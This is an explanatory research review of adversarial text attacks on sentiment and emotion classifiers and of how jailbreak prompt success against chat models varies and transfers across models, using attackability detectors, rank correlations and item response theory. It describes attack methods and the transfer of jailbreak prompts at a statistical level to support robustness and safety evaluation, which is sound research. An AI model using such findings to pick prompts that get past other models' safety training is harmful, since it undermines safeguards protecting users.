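Raina and Gales (2023), in *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks*, extend their definition of attackability from images to text. They separate an attack's rules into two kinds. Rules of the first kind determine which edits the attack may try at all, for example by banning changes to common words such as "the" or by allowing only listed synonyms. With $A(x)$ for the set of sentences these rules permit, the minimal perturbation is

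$$\Delta_k(x) = \min_{\tilde{x}} G(x, \tilde{x}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \tilde{x} \in A(x), \;\; f_k(\tilde{x}) \neq f_k(x).$$

Rules of the second kind limit the distance $G$. An image attack can normally use any picture within its budget, but a text attack chooses from a finite list $A(x)$, which differs between attacks.

Suppose one attack takes synonyms from a dictionary and another takes suggestions from a language model. Against the same classifier, the dictionary attack might need an edit of size 0.10 for review A and 0.30 for review B, while the language-model attack needs 0.25 for A and 0.05 for B. Review A is then easier to attack than B with the dictionary but harder with the language model, even if both attacks search their lists perfectly. An attacker who can use both lists needs at most 0.10 for A and 0.05 for B, because allowing more edits can never make the minimal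 perturbation larger.

### Four classifiers and one attack

Raina and Gales used film reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, labelled positive or negative, and tweets labelled with one of six emotions. They trained their detectors on 872 reviews and 2,000 tweets, and tested them on another 1,820 reviews and 2,000 tweets. The detectors had access to three classifiers, BERT, XLNet and RoBERTa, which were right on 92% to 95% of unaltered samples. The unseen target was a fourth classifier, Electra. All four are transformers with about 110 million weights.

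The main attack was TextFooler, which replaces words with near neighbours in a word embedding and limits both word and sentence distance. Raina and Gales called a sample attackable if the smallest successful edit was below 0.15 and robust if it was above 0.35. The detectors worked as in their image study, and these are the F1 scores for attackable samples:

| Attackable for | Reviews: detector | Reviews: seen models' confidence | Reviews: target's confidence | Tweets: detector | Tweets: seen models' confidence | Tweets: target's confidence |
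|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The target | 0.461 | 0.243 | 0.244 | 0.516 | 0.457 | 0.457 |
| All four models | 0.281 | 0.110 | 0.103 | 0.435 | 0.300 | 0.299 |
| The target, but not all three others | 0.130 | 0.165 | 0.165 | 0.236 | 0.222 | 0.220 |
| The target alone | 0.052 | 0.047 | 0.038 | 0.055 | 0.063 | 0.062 |

For universally attackable samples, the detector beat confidence by a much wider margin than on images. It also beat confidence on samples that were robust for all four models, scoring 0.302 on reviews and 0.091 on tweets, while confidence scored at most 0.165 and 0.028. In two cases, one in each of the last two rows of the table, the detector was not the best at finding attackable samples, although Raina and Gales write that it was best in every setting.

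As with the images, these scores imply an upper limit on how many samples fit each definition. At most 5.4% of the reviews and 17.6% of the tweets can be universally attackable. The detector's score on reviews implies a precision of at least 16%, so the reviews it flagged were at least three times as likely as an average review to be weak for all four models.

At most 14% of the reviews were attackable for Electra, and at most 1.9% were attackable for Electra but not for the other three models. The 14% is probably close to the true share, because both confidence rankings scored almost the same, as they would if the best cut-off flagged nearly everything. If each model were weak on an unrelated 13% of the reviews, about 8.6% would be attackable for Electra alone. To bring that down to 1.9%, the other three models would each have to be weak on nearly half of the reviews. So these classifiers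 probably share most of their weak samples under TextFooler. Because all four learned the task from the same examples, the experiment can't show whether the overlap comes from the wording of the samples or from the training data.

### Different attacks find different weak samples

Raina and Gales then tested the detector on BAE, an attack that takes replacement words from a language model and limits only sentence distance. BAE tends to need smaller edits, so they lowered the threshold for "attackable" to 0.03 to get a comparable number of attackable samples. The detector and both confidence measures each scored 0.555 for universally attackable reviews and 0.582 or 0.583 for tweets.

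Three different rankings are unlikely to get the same score unless the best choice for each was to flag everything. That would mean about 38% of the reviews and 41% of the tweets were universally attackable under BAE, far more than under TextFooler. When attackable samples are this common, flagging everything is hard to beat, so a detector with a little useful information could still get the same score. The test therefore doesn't prove that the detector learned nothing relevant to BAE. For robust reviews, what the detector learned did seem to carry over somewhat, as it scored 0.250 against 0.129 for the seen models' average confidence.

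The rank correlations are clearer evidence. For each classifier, Raina and Gales ranked the validation samples by the smallest successful edit under each attack and compared the two orders:

| | BERT | RoBERTa | XLNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 0.059 | 0.123 | 0.165 |
| Tweets | 0.069 | 0.026 | 0.087 |

The correlations averaged 0.09 for text attacks, compared with 0.82 to 0.95 for image attacks. At 0.09, only about 13% of the weakest tenth of inputs under one attack would also be in the weakest tenth under the other. The same calculation gave about 60% for images, and chance alone would give 10%.

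Different ways of measuring distance could explain some of this disagreement, because TextFooler's sizes depend on words as well as whole sentences. Raina and Gales attribute the disagreement to the different edits that each attack allows, but the image attacks also differed in how they change an input and still agreed. Imperfect searches probably contribute too, since an attack that misses the smallest successful edit adds noise to the ranking. An exhaustive search over short sentences, using the same distance measure for both attacks, would show how much of the disagreement comes from the edits they allow.

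They also ran four attacks on the test reviews, using each attack's default rules. The third, PWWS, takes synonyms from the WordNet dictionary, and the fourth, IGA, limits the share of words it changes. The table shows the percentage of correctly classified reviews that each attack broke. The last row, which is not in the paper, shows the percentage that at least one attack would break if each attack succeeded independently of the others.

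| Attack | BERT | XLNet | RoBERTa | Electra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 80.7 | 79.1 | 85.4 | 76.1 |
| BAE | 63.9 | 60.8 | 65.3 | 60.7 |
| PWWS | 78.2 | 70.8 | 74.9 | 73.3 |
| IGA | 80.6 | 74.4 | 77.0 | 73.9 |
| At least one of the four | 96.1 | 98.1 | 98.0 | 97.3 |
| At least one, if unrelated | 99.7 | 99.4 | 99.7 | 99.3 |

To some extent, the same reviews resist different attacks. On BERT, 3.9% of the reviews survived all four attacks, about 13 times as many as expected if the attacks were unrelated. The overlap is only partial, since with complete overlap the four attacks together would have broken only 80.7% of the reviews. Raina and Gales find it surprising that the attacks together break nearly every review, and take this as further evidence that they work on different samples, but unrelated attacks would have broken even more.

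If text attacks disagree this much, calling a review weak requires naming the attack as well as the model. The two-way analysis in the first section would need the attack as a third factor, and a review could be weak for every model under one attack but strong for every model under another. A defender who wants to protect against any attack would have to count a review as weak if even one attack succeeds, and nearly all of these reviews are weak by that standard. The default rules make the standard too harsh because they often allow unnatural sentences. TextFooler broke 76% of the reviews on Electra under its default rules, but at most 14% were attackable at the stricter threshold of 0.15.

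### How success varies between prompts

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and researchers test this training with fixed sets of prompts, some written to get past it. A prompt written for that purpose is already an attack, so if it works on several models, that is closer to one perturbation transferring between models than to an unaltered input being easy to attack.

Success rates vary widely between prompts. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) infers this from repeated attempts. If a prompt succeeds with probability $p$ on each attempt, it succeeds at least once in $k$ independent attempts with probability $1-(1-p)^k$, which approaches 1 quickly as $k$ grows. The average over many prompts approaches 1 much more slowly, which implies that a long tail of prompts has very small $p$. For example, if half the prompts have $p = 0.5$ and half have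 $p = 0.01$, about 55% succeed at least once in ten attempts. If every prompt had the average $p$ of 0.255, about 95% would.

Models also fail on the same prompts more often than chance would predict. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) tested 480 prompts on three language models and counted 933 unsafe answers out of 1,440, or 64.8%. All three models gave unsafe answers to 200 of the prompts, or 41.7%. If the models failed independently, all three would give unsafe answers to at most $0.648^3$, or about 27%, of the prompts.

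Chang and colleagues provide the most detailed comparison, with 150 models of one billion weights each and 20 responses per model to each of 3,212 prompts. Besides the correlations already mentioned, 0.984 within a pretraining run and 0.811 between runs on the same data, they found one of 0.779 between runs on different data. If success rates vary about equally within each model, the correlation between two models equals the share of the variation they have in common. The differences between the three figures then give a rough split, which Chang and colleagues do not calculate:

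| Source of variation in which prompts succeed | Share |
|---|---|
| The prompt, across all models | 78% |
| Pretraining data | 3% |
| Pretraining run | 17% |
| Random seed of later training | 2% |

Most of the variation is therefore associated with the prompt, but all 150 models had the same architecture and safety training, so the 78% could include weaknesses that came from either. The small share for pretraining data is evidence against the view that shared pretraining data explains shared weaknesses. Pretraining data mattered much more for how often a model failed overall, accounting for 49% of the variance between models.

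Separate runs were fairly similar in which harmful requests and wordings were generally effective, but much less similar in which combinations were. In 1,212 of the prompts, each request and wording appeared in many combinations, so Chang and colleagues could separate the effect of the request from the effect of its wording. When they subtracted both effects, the gap in correlation between models from the same run and models from separate runs grew from 0.210 to 0.525. The correlation between separate runs on what was left can therefore have been at most about 0.48.

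The most effective prompts mostly carried over to other models. The top 10% of prompts by success rate on one model succeeded about 7% less often on a model from another run on the same data, and about 8% less often on a model trained on different data. Very high success rates carried over less reliably. A prompt that succeeded at least 90% of the time on one model did so on a second model in 75.0% of cases when the two shared a pretraining run, 60.9% when they shared only the data, and 58.7% when they shared neither.

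Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, collected answers from a larger group of 192 models to 5,255 test questions, most of them harmful requests and the rest tests of truthfulness or needless refusal. Many of the questions were passed by nearly every model or failed by nearly every model. But 41 pairs of models with closely matched scores differed on a median of 1,052 questions, about a fifth of the total. Some of that is noise, since models' answers also differed from their own earlier ones on a median of 2.8% of questions in one test and 25% in another.

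Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted a standard model from educational testing, in which the probability of a safe answer is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}.$$

Here $\theta$ is the language model's ability, $b$ is the question's difficulty, and $a$ is how sharply the question separates weak models from strong ones. If $a$ were the same for every question, the same questions would be hardest for every model. When $a$ varies, the order can change. For example, if one question has $a = 1$ and $b = 0$ and another has $a = 3$ and $b = 0.5$, a model with $\theta = 0$ answers the first safely 50% of the time and the second 18% of the time. A model with $\theta = 2$ answers them safely 88% and 99% of the time, so the first question is harder for that model. Statistical tests rejected equal values of $a$ on all eight benchmarks, although equal values scored better on seven under a criterion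 that penalises extra parameters more heavily.

In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) fitted the same kind of model to six benchmarks. They warn that the fitted difficulties depend on which language models they tested, and advise against treating these difficulties as "intrinsic properties of the items themselves".

The success rates also depend on how the answers are judged. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) report that one group of attacks succeeded 96.0% of the time when judged by keyword matching and 2.7% when judged by a language model. A judge that misreads the answers to the same prompts for every model would make the models look more alike than they are. To check for this, Chang and colleagues themselves labelled 1,200 answers from four models. With their labels, the correlation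 between models from the same run was still 0.156 higher than between models from separate runs. With the automatic judge's labels for the same answers, the difference was 0.203.
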